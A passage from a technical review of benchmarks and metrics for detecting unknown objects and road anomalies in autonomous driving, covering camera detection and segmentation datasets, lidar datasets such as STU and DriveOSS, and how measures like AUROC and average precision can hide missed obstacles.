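The boxes on ID images aren't all correct either. At one threshold, Görnhardt and colleagues' method rejected 5.00% of these boxes. The object detector had made a mistake in most of the rejected boxes (4.73 of the 5.00 percentage points), such as naming the wrong class or boxing an empty spot. In failure detection, rejecting these faulty boxes would count as raising correct alarms. The ID and OOD images also come from different collections, and Lee and colleagues cite an analysis in which VOS lost most of its advantage when both came from COCO.

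### Counting the objects without a box

Montoya and colleagues first counted the images in the VOS benchmark on which Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, predicted nothing. When the detector was trained on BDD100K, these made up 59% of the OpenImages photographs and 45% of the COCO ones. When it was trained on Pascal-VOC, the figures were 27% and 36%. The AUROC for the worst combination, BDD100K with OpenImages, is therefore computed from about 40% of the OOD images.

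They then rebuilt the benchmark. A program removed images labelled with known classes, and the researchers inspected the rest by hand for known objects without labels. They divided the images for Pascal-VOC into a near group, with objects such as zebras, foxes and laptops that resemble a known class, and a far group with everything else. They also added new images to both groups after checking each one. For BDD100K they only removed images with people, and called the remainder "farther" because its images are less similar to the ID images according to CLIP. The rebuilt benchmark has six splits and 7,767 images.

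To measure what happens to each unknown object, they took four metrics from open-set detection, in which the object detector itself is meant to find unknown objects, and adapted one of them. A box matches an object if their overlap is more than half of the area they cover together. Each labelled unknown object is then found ($TP$) if the score flags a matching box, mistaken for a known class ($FN^M$) if the score accepts a matching box, or ignored ($FN^D$) if no box matches it. $FP$ is the number of flagged boxes that match no labelled unknown object.

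$$\text{Unknown recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN^M+FN^D},\qquad \text{unknown precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},$$

$$\text{normalised open-set error}=\frac{FN^M}{TP+FN^M+FN^D}.$$

The fourth metric is average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds.

Suppose the OOD images in a small test show five unknown objects, and the object detector also draws a box around a shadow.

| In the OOD images | Name on the box | OOD score | Outcome |
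|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | cyclist | 0.9 | found |
| Sofa | car | 0.8 | found |
| Chain | no box | – | ignored |
| Ladder | no box | – | ignored |
| Tyre | no box | – | ignored |
| Shadow | car | 0.7 | false alarm |

If four boxes on ID images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, all 12 pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 100%. With a threshold just above 0.4, unknown recall is 2/5 = 40%, unknown precision is 2/3 = 67% and the normalised open-set error is 0. The AUROC calculation omits three of the five unknown objects because the detector reported no boxes for them.

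AUROC can even fall when the object detector improves. If the detector also boxed the tyre but labelled it "car", and the box scored 0.15, only 13 of 16 pairs would be in the right order and AUROC would drop to 81%. Unknown recall would stay at 40%, and the open-set error would rise to 20%. But the vehicle would arguably be safer, because it would now have an obstacle to brake for.

### Results in the near, far and farther splits

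On average across several object detectors, the OOD scores detected about 14% of the unknown objects in the near splits. In the farther splits, scores based on features alone detected about 9%, and scores that use the class outputs, alone or combined with features, detected about 3%.

The results for a standard Faster R-CNN on the COCO splits show how little AUROC can reveal about unknown objects that the detector never reports. GEN uses the class probabilities, and LaRD uses features from an intermediate layer of the network. The last column, calculated for this reference, is 100% minus the sum of the two columns before it.

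| Split | Score | AUROC | Found | Mistaken for a known class | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | GEN | 87.4% | 26.1% | 14.3% | 59.6% |
| Near | LaRD | 73.8% | 4.3% | 39.9% | 55.8% |
| Far | GEN | 84.5% | 11.0% | 8.7% | 80.3% |
| Far | LaRD | 68.6% | 3.1% | 17.5% | 79.4% |
| Farther | GEN | 78.8% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 95.0% |
| Farther | LaRD | 96.6% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 95.1% |

LaRD's AUROC is 23 points higher on the farther split than on the near one, yet it found about 4% of the objects in both. Only about 5% of the objects in the farther split had a matching box, so even a perfect score could not have found more. The choice of score mainly affects how many of the objects with a box are found rather than mistaken.

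In image classification, near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect than far-OOD inputs. Here the object detector boxed near-OOD objects more often, so the scores could flag more of them, but more of them were also mistaken for known classes. Montoya and colleagues suggest that resemblance to a known class helps with locating an object. If so, a deer on a road would be more likely than a chain to be boxed, and also more likely to be mistaken for a known class.

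The comparison with the farther splits is less reliable because the object detector's training data changes as well as the distance. With RT-DETR, a newer object detector, the Mahalanobis score found 22.8% of the unknown objects in the near COCO split, 6.6% in the far one and 25.0% in the farther one. Montoya and colleagues started from a version of RT-DETR pretrained on COCO, so it had probably learned to draw boxes around many of these objects before they counted as unknown.

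AUROC has some use in this setting. Across all the results, it correlated with recall, open-set error and average precision at between 0.56 and 0.70 in absolute value. This is plausible because a better score finds more objects among a given set of boxes. AUROC did not correlate with precision on unknown objects.

### CODA and the recall of ordinary object detectors

FindMeIfYouCan's OOD splits contain everyday photographs, whereas CODA consists of road scenes. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines a corner case as an object that blocks, or is about to block, a possible path of the vehicle and that either belongs to no common class of driving datasets or is an unusual example of one, such as an overturned truck.

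They searched three driving datasets. The largest, ONCE, has a million scenes recorded in China. For ONCE, they removed the ground from each lidar scan, grouped the remaining points into objects and projected these onto the camera image as boxes. They then used one network to discard buildings, vegetation and other background, and an object detector to discard anything it recognised as a common class. This left about 10% of the scenes, from which 1,057 were selected by hand. They also picked 443 scenes by hand from KITTI and nuScenes, using existing labels for uncommon objects.

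CODA's 1,500 scenes contain 5,937 corner cases in 34 classes. More than 90% of the corner cases belong to novel classes, such as dogs and strollers. Most of the corner cases are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment. Three quarters of the scenes are in clear weather, and 9% are at night.

The main metric is average recall, the share of objects with a matching box, averaged over increasingly strict overlap requirements. For Cascade R-CNN trained on the driving dataset SODA10M, average recall fell from 51.6% on ordinary test images to 8.3% on CODA's corner cases. The best result was 12.8%, from RetinaNet trained on BDD100K. ORE, which is designed to report unknown objects as "unknown", reached 8.3% on all corner cases and 3.4% on the novel classes.

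The selection process partly explains the low figures, because it removed objects that a detector of the same type as Cascade R-CNN already recognised. RetinaNet's 12.8% drops to 10.2% on the ONCE scenes alone. But in the KITTI scenes, which people selected without that filter, Faster R-CNN still found only 8.3% of the large corner cases at an overlap of 0.5. It found 28.8% at an overlap of 0.3, so some of the misses at 0.5 were badly placed boxes. The lidar procedure found 44.9% and 63.9% of the same objects at those two overlaps, without having learned their classes.

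Later recall figures are much higher. In *Multimodal-Enhanced Objectness Learner for Corner Case Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2024) reached 76.6% recall on corner cases, against 5.3% for ORE. They used a larger version of CODA with about 10,000 scenes, so the result isn't comparable with those from 2022. They also trained on 100 labelled CODA images and used models pretrained on more than a million other images, so many of the test objects were no longer new to their system.

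Later papers use CODA for other purposes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (2024) introduces CODA-LM, which tests how well models describe the scenes and suggest what the driver should do. CODA-LM has 9,768 images, according to *RAC3* (2024). *VLM-C4L* (2025) uses CODA images with glare and fog to test the detection of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, which are familiar objects in changed conditions.

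### Object detectors that learn to box unknown objects

Ilyas and colleagues used an image generator to insert unusual objects into street scenes, then trained object detectors to detect them as one additional class. They tested one of these detectors on real road obstacles from OoDIS, a benchmark that scores individual anomalies. It found 474 of 557 obstacles, with 471 false alarms. A detector trained with VOS found 16, and an ordinary detector found 142 when all its boxes counted as possible unknown objects. Accuracy on known classes was slightly lower with the additional class, at 40.6% compared with 42.2% for the ordinary detector.

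Another option is an open-vocabulary object detector, which looks for whatever a text prompt describes. *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection* (2024) found that two of these, including Grounding DINO, did better in unusual street scenes than VOS and an ordinary object detector. However, Grounding DINO did badly with the long prompt "unexpected items abandoned scattered along a road". *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes pasting generated objects into different parts of a road scene. Grounding DINO consistently missed the objects in some areas, and those areas changed with the prompt.

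### Recall and incomplete labels

Recall is measured only against labelled objects. Suppose a photograph shows five unknown objects but only three are labelled. If a system correctly flags one labelled object and both unlabelled ones, its measured recall and precision are both 1/3, although it found three of the five objects and raised no false alarms. Montoya and colleagues acknowledge that their OOD images contain unlabelled unknown objects, and they keep AUROC alongside the new metrics partly because it doesn't depend on those labels.

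Görnhardt and colleagues ran another test on images containing both known and unknown objects, and avoided the problem by leaving out every box that matched no label. Their AUROC was 94.1%, but the test still doesn't cover unknown objects for which the detector drew no box.

CODA has labels only for corner cases, so a correct box around an ordinary car would count as a false alarm. Li, Chen and colleagues therefore rely on recall, which a detector can raise by drawing more boxes. When trained on SODA10M, RetinaNet drew an average of 86 boxes per image and had a recall of 11.9%, while Cascade R-CNN drew 21 and had a recall of 8.3%. With a limit of ten boxes per image, their recall was almost equal, at 5.4% and 5.5%.

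CODA's labels also depend on which objects the lidar procedure detected. In ONCE, people examined only scenes where the procedure had proposed an object, and it discarded clusters that were very small or far away. Removing the ground points also removed small objects lying on the road, such as tin cans and branches. A thin chain close to the ground could be lost in the same way, and the scene would then be missing from the recall calculation.

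## Camera datasets of real road anomalies

Anomaly segmentation does not depend on a detector drawing a box around an unknown object. A segmentation network assigns every pixel of a camera image to a known class, such as road, car or person, so, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, an unknown object always receives a prediction, even if its scores are low. An anomaly detector built on the network then gives every pixel an OOD score. MSP works the same way here as in image classification, but with one score per pixel instead of per image.

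To raise an alarm, the system must turn these scores into obstacles. The usual method flags every pixel above a threshold and treats each connected patch of flagged pixels as one region. Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues note in *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* that this often produces fragments and many false alarms. For example, if only some pixels of a chain across a road score above the threshold, the system could detect a few scattered specks instead of one obstacle.

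### How researchers obtained the images

Most segmentation networks in this field train on Cityscapes, a collection of European street scenes with 19 classes. "Anomaly" usually means an object that fits none of these classes.

The oldest of the datasets, *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016), comes from the carmaker Daimler. It focuses on lost cargo and cites a figure of 25,000 US crashes a year due to road debris. The researchers placed 37 types of object, including pallets, tyres and toys, on roads and parking lots, and filmed 112 short sequences at 13 locations with a stereo camera. They labelled every tenth frame, 2,104 in all, and excluded some objects less than 5 cm high from the scoring as harmless. The dataset also counts children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes has classes for both.

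Fishyscapes, a later benchmark, reuses some of these frames. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) explains that the benchmark's makers selected 100 validation and 275 test images, avoiding known objects such as people. They also extended the labels from the road to the rest of the scene. Another part of Fishyscapes uses artificially inserted objects.

In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) objected that these datasets contain many frames but little variety. For example, one *Lost and Found* sequence supplies 18 test images, several nearly identical. The group built two new test sets and kept the labels private, so researchers have to submit their predictions for scoring.

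RoadAnomaly21 has 100 photographs from the web, each of a different scene. Anomalies such as animals, tractors, carriages and a jet ski can appear anywhere in the image. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images of objects that researchers placed on roads in Switzerland and Germany, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Its scoring covers only the road, and any object there counts as an obstacle, whether or not its class is known. Chan and colleagues chose this definition partly because the distinction between a car, a van and a rickshaw is unclear and because a vehicle must avoid all three.

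*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) presents ISSU, a newer dataset whose anomalies were not staged. Its images come from existing recordings of Indian traffic, with labels for both the 19 known classes and the anomalies. It has 980 still test images and 1,140 labelled frames from dashcam videos, and counts only anomalies on the road or within two metres of it. ISSU excludes auto-rickshaws from scoring because they are common in India, whereas RoadAnomaly21 counts a rickshaw as an anomaly.

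| Dataset | Test images | Source | Objects | Light and weather | What counts as an anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 1,068 | Objects placed on German roads | Pallets, tyres, toys and other lost cargo | Clear, by day | Labelled obstacles on the road, including children and bicycles |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 | Selected frames from Lost and Found | Mostly lost cargo | Clear, by day | Objects outside the Cityscapes classes |
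| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | Web photographs from many countries | 26 types, mostly animals and unusual vehicles | Clear, some snow | Objects outside the Cityscapes classes, anywhere in the image |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | Objects placed on Swiss and German roads | 31 types, including toys, sleighs and tree stumps | Clear, wet or snowy; 85 extra images at night or in extreme weather | Any object on the road |
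| ISSU | 980 stills, 1,140 video frames | Recordings of Indian traffic | Tyres, animals, barricades, cones, rope, potholes | Day, night, rain, fog | Uncommon things outside the Cityscapes classes, on or near the road |

### Why pixel scores favour large objects

The main pixel-level measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which some papers call average precision. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an anomaly, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags. The area summarises both over all thresholds, and a larger area is better.

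Researchers prefer average precision to AUROC because anomalies cover so little of most images. In RoadObstacle21, they make up 0.12% of all pixels, while ordinary road makes up 39.08%. By this reference's calculation, a detector that flags 95% of the obstacle pixels and only 0.8% of the road pixels still flags about 2.7 road pixels for every obstacle pixel it detects. These false alarms lower precision, but AUROC uses the false positive rate, which looks almost perfect at 0.8%.

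Every anomalous pixel has the same weight in the score, so large objects dominate. The labelled regions in RoadAnomaly21 range from 122 to 883,319 pixels, so the largest counts about 7,000 times as much as the smallest. Distance also reduces an object's weight. A tyre that covers 4,000 pixels at 10 metres covers only about 250 at 40 metres, so it counts less when the car has more room to react. Pinggera and colleagues noted this bias in 2016 and added a measure that gives each object equal weight.

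*SegmentMeIfYouCan* addresses it with component-level measures. A component is a connected patch of pixels with the same label. For each labelled anomaly $a$, the adjusted intersection over union (sIoU) is

$$\text{sIoU}(a)=\frac{|a\cap P_a|}{|a\cup(P_a\setminus O_a)|},$$

where $P_a$ contains the pixels of all predicted patches that touch $a$, and $O_a$ contains the pixels of all other labelled anomalies. The anomaly counts as found if its sIoU is above a threshold $\tau$. A predicted patch counts as a false alarm if the share of its pixels that lie on anomalies is $\tau$ or less. With $TP$ anomalies found, $FN$ missed and $FP$ false alarms, the component score is

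$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FN+FP},$$

which Chan and colleagues average over eleven values of $\tau$ from 0.25 to 0.75.

Leaving out the pixels in $O_a$ matters when one predicted patch covers two anomalies. Suppose two sheep of 1,000 pixels each are separated by a gap of 20 pixels, and a detector flags both sheep and the gap as one patch. Ordinary intersection over union gives each sheep 1,000/2,020, or 0.50. The sIoU leaves out the other sheep's pixels and gives each sheep 1,000/1,020, or 0.98.

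The next example has a cow of 20,000 pixels and a tyre of 400 pixels. Detector A flags 18,000 pixels of the cow and none of the tyre. Detector B flags 14,400 pixels of the cow and 360 of the tyre, along with 100 pixels of road next to the tyre.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous pixels flagged | 18,000 of 20,400 (88%) | 14,760 of 20,400 (72%) |
| Pixel-level $F_1$ | 94% | 84% |
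| sIoU of the cow | 18,000/20,000 = 0.90 | 14,400/20,000 = 0.72 |
| sIoU of the tyre | 0 | 360/500 = 0.72 |
| Component $F_1$ at $\tau=0.5$ | 67% | 100% |
| Component $F_1$, average | 67% | 91% |

Detector A scores higher at the pixel level, although it misses the tyre completely. Detector B scores higher at the component level because it finds both objects at every threshold except 0.75.

Published results show the same conflict. On RoadObstacle21, maximised entropy had a pixel-level area under the precision–recall curve of 85.1%, compared with 52.6% for road inpainting. Yet at $\tau=0.25$, maximised entropy missed 136 of the 388 obstacles, while road inpainting missed only 79. Nobody could have inferred from the 85.1% score that maximised entropy would miss about a third of the obstacles. But road inpainting also raised 580 false alarms, compared with 151 for maximised entropy, and maximised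 entropy might have found more obstacles at a lower threshold.

The component scores also depend on a filter that a vehicle could not copy exactly. Chan and colleagues discard predicted patches smaller than 50 pixels on RoadObstacle21 and 500 pixels on RoadAnomaly21, thresholds based on the smallest labelled anomalies. Without the filter, the average component score of maximised entropy on RoadObstacle21 falls from 54.2% to 30.3%, because there are many more tiny false alarms. The filter is optional. On a real road, tracking patches over several frames might remove many of these alarms, but that can't be tested on still images.

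### OoDIS and the scoring of separate objects

Component scores treat a flock of touching sheep as one anomaly. In *OoDIS*, Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) relabelled the test images of RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 and Fishyscapes Lost and Found so that each object has its own outline and box. This turned 262 components in RoadAnomaly21 into 739 objects. They argue that a vehicle needs to know about individual objects to predict how a scene will develop. Chan and colleagues had argued that the location of anomalies matters more for driving than their number.

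OoDIS uses average precision over objects, and counts a predicted object as correct if its overlap with a labelled one meets a threshold. AP50 uses a threshold of 50%, while AP is the average over thresholds from 50% to 95%.

UGainS did best in the first results, with an AP of 25.2% for object outlines. It passes points from suspicious areas to a general segmentation model, which outlines the objects. Mask2Anomaly, which groups suspicious pixels into objects without that extra model, reached 13.7%. UGainS was better on objects under 1,000 pixels (8.5% against 1.3%), but Mask2Anomaly was better on objects over 10,000 pixels (32.2% against 17.4%).

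Box detection has improved quickly since then. On RoadObstacle21, box AP50 rose from 11.5% with UGainS to 87.5% with the best detector that Ilyas and colleagues trained on generated obstacles. They note that RoadObstacle21 closely matches their training images, in which small objects are scattered on the road in front of the car. Their best AP50 on RoadAnomaly21 was 37.3%.

The table compares these results with recent pixel-level and component-level ones. The pixel-level figures are the highest test results listed by Wizwand, a third-party tracker, and may not be the official record. The component scores come from *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), whose method adds information from a language model about class names to Mask2Anomaly.

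| Measure | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels: precision–recall area | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| Components: average $F_1$ | 48.7% | 70.1% |
| Separate objects: AP50 for boxes | 37.3% | 87.5% |
| Separate objects: AP for boxes | 29.4% | 57.6% |

The comparison is most direct for RoadAnomaly21, where all the measures use the same 100 images. For RoadObstacle21, OoDIS adds the 85 images taken at night or in extreme weather. The figures come from different methods and measure different things, so the 56-point gap between 93.8% and 37.3% is not a drop in any one system's performance.

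Much of the gap on RoadAnomaly21 probably comes from crowded scenes. Some of its photographs show dozens of sheep, while the training images of Ilyas and colleagues contain at most three inserted objects each. A car that flags the flock as a single mass will still brake, so the object score is too strict here. But a detector can get a high pixel score and still miss a lone sheep 50 metres ahead of the flock, and the car would reach that sheep first.

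Some papers report results only on images with public labels. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports results on the validation sets of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, which have 10 and 30 images. Chan and colleagues had warned that these sets don't represent the test data. Road inpainting reached 90.4% on the 30 validation images of RoadObstacle21, compared with 52.6% on the test images.

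### Methods from image classification on road scenes

Chan and colleagues compared three detectors designed for whole images (MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score) with methods designed for segmentation. Embedding density learns which features are common in Cityscapes images. SynBoost regenerates the scene from the network's predicted labels and compares it with the photograph. Maximised entropy retrains the network to give uncertain predictions for objects from COCO. The table gives each method's pixel-level area under the precision–recall curve. The first row, calculated for this reference, shows what random scores would achieve.

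| Method | Lost and Found | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.8% | 0.3% | 14.4% | 0.3% |
| MSP | 30.1% | 5.6% | 28.0% | 15.7% |
| ODIN | 51.0% | 15.5% | 33.1% | 21.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.0% | 32.9% | 20.0% | 20.9% |
| Embedding density | 61.7% | 8.9% | 37.5% | 0.8% |
| SynBoost | 81.8% | 64.9% | 56.4% | 70.3% |
| Maximised entropy | 77.9% | 44.3% | 85.5% | 85.1% |

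All three image-level methods perform far worse than the best method on each of the four datasets. Their order also varies between datasets. The Mahalanobis score, which ranked seventeenth of 19 in the ImageNet results from OpenOOD v1.5, is the best of the three on both versions of Lost and Found and the worst on RoadAnomaly21. Three methods are too few for a meaningful rank correlation with ImageNet, but a developer who picked the best of them from ImageNet results would still have chosen a method far worse than the best road method.

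MSP and maximised entropy use the same network design, so most of the difference between 28.0% and 85.5% must come from retraining with COCO images. Part of that gain may come from training on animals, because COCO includes cows, sheep, horses and elephants, and most anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 are animals. Maximised entropy reached 92.2% on images with only animals, 79.0% on those with only unusual vehicles and 51.6% on those with other objects, such as tents and cones.

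The road surface can greatly affect a detector's results. Embedding density reached 61.7% on Lost and Found, where the streets and camera are much like those of Cityscapes. It fell to 0.8%, hardly better than random scores, on RoadObstacle21, which includes gravel, bricks and cracked asphalt. A detector that has learned what Cityscapes looks like can give an unfamiliar road surface as high an anomaly score as an unfamiliar object.

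Laskar and colleagues found a similar effect in the leading methods from the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* leaderboard. One of them, RbA, flags regions that fit none of the known classes. When set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels in the ISSU stills, it wrongly flagged 3.9% of the ordinary pixels after training on Indian roads with extra images of unknown objects, and 80.7% after training on Cityscapes.

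Changing which part of the image is scored can reverse the ranking of two methods. With both methods trained on Cityscapes, RbA had an area under the precision–recall curve of 56.4% on whole ISSU images, compared with 11.4% for PixOOD, which judges each pixel by its features. When Laskar and colleagues scored only the road and the anomalies, PixOOD led by 92.3% to 76.1%. Scoring only the road requires someone to have marked it correctly beforehand. A vehicle has to find the road itself, and a good score on an obstacle won't help if the vehicle's software mistakes that obstacle for part of the verge.

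### Which hazards the images show

Lost cargo and animals are well represented. In RoadAnomaly21, 59 of the 100 images contain only animals as anomalies, 23 contain only vehicles, and seven contain both. Lost and Found and RoadObstacle21 consist mainly of small objects lying on the road. The papers do not single out chains or gates, which led to the Waymo recall of May 2025, although ISSU has rope and barricades. Flood water and misleading arrangements of cones are hard to represent in datasets that label one object at a time.

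People in unusual postures are missing almost by definition, because "person" is a Cityscapes class. Someone crawling across a road is therefore not an anomaly in RoadAnomaly21 or ISSU. Lost and Found did include children, but Fishyscapes avoided images with people, and Chan and colleagues also removed them from their version of Lost and Found. RoadObstacle21's definition of an obstacle would cover the woman with the bicycle in Tempe, but the dataset contains only objects that also count as anomalies. A towed pickup that sticks out into the next lane would likewise count as an ordinary car.

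Datasets other than ISSU have few images of night or bad weather. Chan and colleagues left their 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather out of the main results because the images differ so much from the training data. Maximised entropy scored 41.0% on the night scenes and 30.5% in snowstorms, compared with 85.1% on the main test set. Within the main set, it scored 98.6% on gravel but 43.2% on wet roads that reflected the sun. Obstacle size also affects the measure, so differences in size may explain some of this variation.

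In ISSU, low light, which includes rain and fog, affected some measures much more than others. For RbA trained on Indian roads with the extra images, the precision–recall area on the stills fell only from 79.6% by day to 75.4% in low light. But the share of ordinary pixels it had to flag to catch 95% of the anomalous ones rose from 3.4% to 74.4%. Most anomalous pixels were still easy to detect, but the hardest few percent became almost indistinguishable from the rest of the scene.

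By placing objects by hand, researchers can film the same obstacle at several distances without waiting for a hazard to occur by chance. However, they also decide what is on the road. For RoadObstacle21, they picked from the objects available to them, and each one is surrounded by empty road. Laskar and colleagues rate the clutter from other traffic as "none" in both Lost and Found and RoadObstacle21. Such scenes don't include objects half hidden behind a moving car, which would leave little time to react.

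Web photographs aren't staged, but they are selected, because somebody thought the scene worth photographing and sharing. A cow in the middle of the road is more likely to end up online than a grey exhaust pipe at dusk. Many of the pictures also don't come from a car's camera, so the animals can be much larger in the frame than they would be when a driver first needs to see them. ISSU comes closest to a sample of what a vehicle encounters, but only for the Indian roads in its recordings, and its makers excluded unknown objects that were common there. Chan and colleagues say that their benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment".

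## Lidar datasets of real road anomalies

Many autonomous vehicles carry lidar as well as cameras. Lidar works in the dark, so it could help in the night scenes that most camera datasets lack, but it samples the road much more sparsely than a camera. It sends out laser pulses in fixed directions and records each reflection it detects as one point with a position and an intensity.

### Why small and dark objects return few points

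The two main datasets of real anomalies both use the Ouster OS1-128, a lidar whose 128 beams span 45 degrees vertically. Neighbouring beams are about 6 cm apart at 10 metres and 31 cm apart at 50 metres. Four or five beams hit a 30 cm tall bucket at 10 metres, but at most one hits it at 50 metres. The horizontal spacing between points also grows with distance, so a bucket that returns 100 points at 10 metres returns about four at 50 metres. At 20 metres, where the beams are 12 cm apart, a taut chain 2 cm thick can hang between two of them and return no points.

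Dark objects return less light. Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, model the intensity of a reflection as

$$i=\frac{\rho\,\max(0,\cos\theta)}{d^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of light that the surface reflects, $\theta$ is the angle at which the beam hits it (zero if head-on), and $d$ is the distance. By this formula, a surface that reflects 5% of the light at 40 metres gives 1/160 of the intensity of one that reflects 50% at 10 metres. If a reflection is too weak for the sensor to register, there is no point to score.

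Segmentation and anomaly scoring work on lidar points as they do on camera pixels. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show an armchair that a network classified as road. They also point out that most training points come from roads and buildings, and very few from bicycles. Networks tend to favour common classes, so confidence-based anomaly scores can be high for classes that are known but rare.

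### Spotting the Unexpected

Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, recorded 72 driving sequences with a lidar and eight cameras. Two sequences contain no anomalies and are used for training and for checking known classes. In 68 of the other 70, the team placed objects such as buckets, chairs, ladders and a surfboard on quiet roads, with spotters watching for traffic. Only the remaining two show objects the team came across while driving, such as a bucket on a highway. The public validation set has 19 of the anomaly sequences, and the hidden test set has 51.

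The scoring covers only points within 50 metres and objects with at least five points, so it would leave out the distant bucket, which has four. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared from 30 metres per second (108 km/h) needs 64 metres to stop, which is more than the scored range. The scoring also excludes objects such as parking meters and lamps, which appear in the training data without a class of their own, so a detector can flag every lamp post as an anomaly without lowering its score.

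At the point level, STU uses AUROC, average precision and FPR95, with anomalies as the positive class. For the object-level scores, researchers group the flagged points into predicted objects. A labelled object counts as found if a predicted one overlaps it by more than half. Panoptic quality (PQ) multiplies the average overlap of the found objects by the object-level $F_1$ score.

Nekrasov and colleagues adapted five methods from image segmentation, and all did badly. The best, a deep ensemble of three separately trained networks, had an average precision of 5.17% on the test set. Its precision fell from 8.49% for points 10 to 20 metres away to 0.03% at 40 to 50 metres. Max-Logit, which had beaten ensembles on camera images, had an average precision of 0.95%. The networks often assigned anomalies to a known class with high confidence, such as labelling a chair "other vehicle".

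### Later results on STU

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made artificial anomalies for training by pulling patches of road points together and raising them by 25 to 75 cm. Their network has two outputs for each known class, one as evidence for the class and one as evidence for an unknown object. The score compares the two groups:

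$$\Delta E(x)=\log\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{unknown}}e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{i\in\text{known}}e^{f_i(x)}}.$$

LIDO, the detector by Mosco and colleagues, trains without anomalies. It learns a typical feature vector for each known class and gives a point a high score if its features are far from all of these vectors and its class probabilities are spread out. A second branch learns to give known classes long feature vectors, so a short vector suggests an anomaly. The final score is the average of the two branches' scores.

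Whether Relative Energy Learning or LIDO is better depends on the metric. On the validation set, Relative Energy Learning has an FPR95 of 9.60% and an average precision of 10.68%. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports an FPR95 of 34.85% and an average precision of 27.54% for LIDO. LIDO does better among the highest-scoring points, which matter most for average precision, but worse on the hardest few percent of anomalous points, which determine FPR95.

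Zhang and colleagues report that the validation set has 193,879,969 scored points, of which 87,499, or about one in 2,200, are anomalous. When LIDO detects 95% of the anomalous points, it also flags 67.54 million ordinary ones. Per scan, that is about 34,500 ordinary points flagged and 42 anomalous points detected. Nearly all of the flagged ordinary points lie on the road surface.

The Neural Distribution Prior made much more progress. It creates training anomalies by raising patches of road in a smooth random pattern, and it learns to correct for differences in confidence between classes. The next table gives results on the hidden test set. We calculated the last column from the published recall and $F_1$ scores.

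| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Average precision | PQ | Objects found | False objects per object found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Logit | 84.5% | 81.5% | 0.95% | 1.8% | 26.1% | 89 |
| Deep ensemble | 86.7% | 58.1% | 5.2% | 8.8% | 16.8% | 12 |
| Relative Energy Learning | 96.3% | 21.7% | 10.2% | 9.7% | 34.0% | 13 |
| Neural Distribution Prior | 99.3% | 3.3% | 61.3% | 25.0% | 25.6% | 1.5 |

The Neural Distribution Prior's average precision was more than 60 times as high as Max-Logit's because it raised far fewer false alarms, which matters a great deal in a vehicle. But it found about as many objects as Max-Logit. This count is strict, because a detector that flags less than half of a chair gets no credit for finding it.

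The Neural Distribution Prior outperforms Relative Energy Learning by much more on STU than on an older test. Before STU, researchers often treated leftover classes of the SemanticKITTI driving dataset as anomalies. On that test, average precision is 70.12% for the Neural Distribution Prior and 67.32% for Relative Energy Learning, a difference of 2.8 points. On the STU validation set, the difference is 64 points.

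The best validation result comes from Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*. Their detector uses up to four earlier scans and also checks how well it can reconstruct a point's features from patterns learned on normal scans. It reaches 90.03% average precision and 0.08% FPR95, and finds 65.7% of the anomalous objects.

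The detector could do worse on the hidden test set. The Neural Distribution Prior's average precision fell from 74.2% on validation to 61.3% on test, and the share of objects it found fell from 50.5% to 25.6%. An FPR95 of 0.08% also does not rule out many missed objects, because a detector can miss 5% of anomalous points at that threshold. That 5% is about 4,375 points, which could be every point on 875 objects of five points each. The validation set has about 2,330 objects, counting an object once for each scan it appears in. Objects with few points tend to be small or far away.

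### DriveOSS

STU covers only clear daytime conditions. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,661 frames from 52 scenes, recorded in clear, night, cloudy, rainy and snowy conditions. The recording car had the same lidar model as STU and six cameras. Nineteen scenes contain only known classes. The other 33 also contain unknown objects, some placed deliberately and some met by chance. These 33 are split into 17 validation scenes and 16 test scenes, with the two sets recorded in different places.

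An object counts as an outlier if it is outside the 19 known classes and is on the drivable surface or immediately next to it. Permanent fixtures away from the road, such as benches and bus shelters, don't count for or against a detector. The outliers include boxes, office chairs, ladders, metal barriers, shopping carts and fallen signs. This rule is closer to a definition of a hazard than class membership alone, but it treats a cardboard box and a metal barrier alike.

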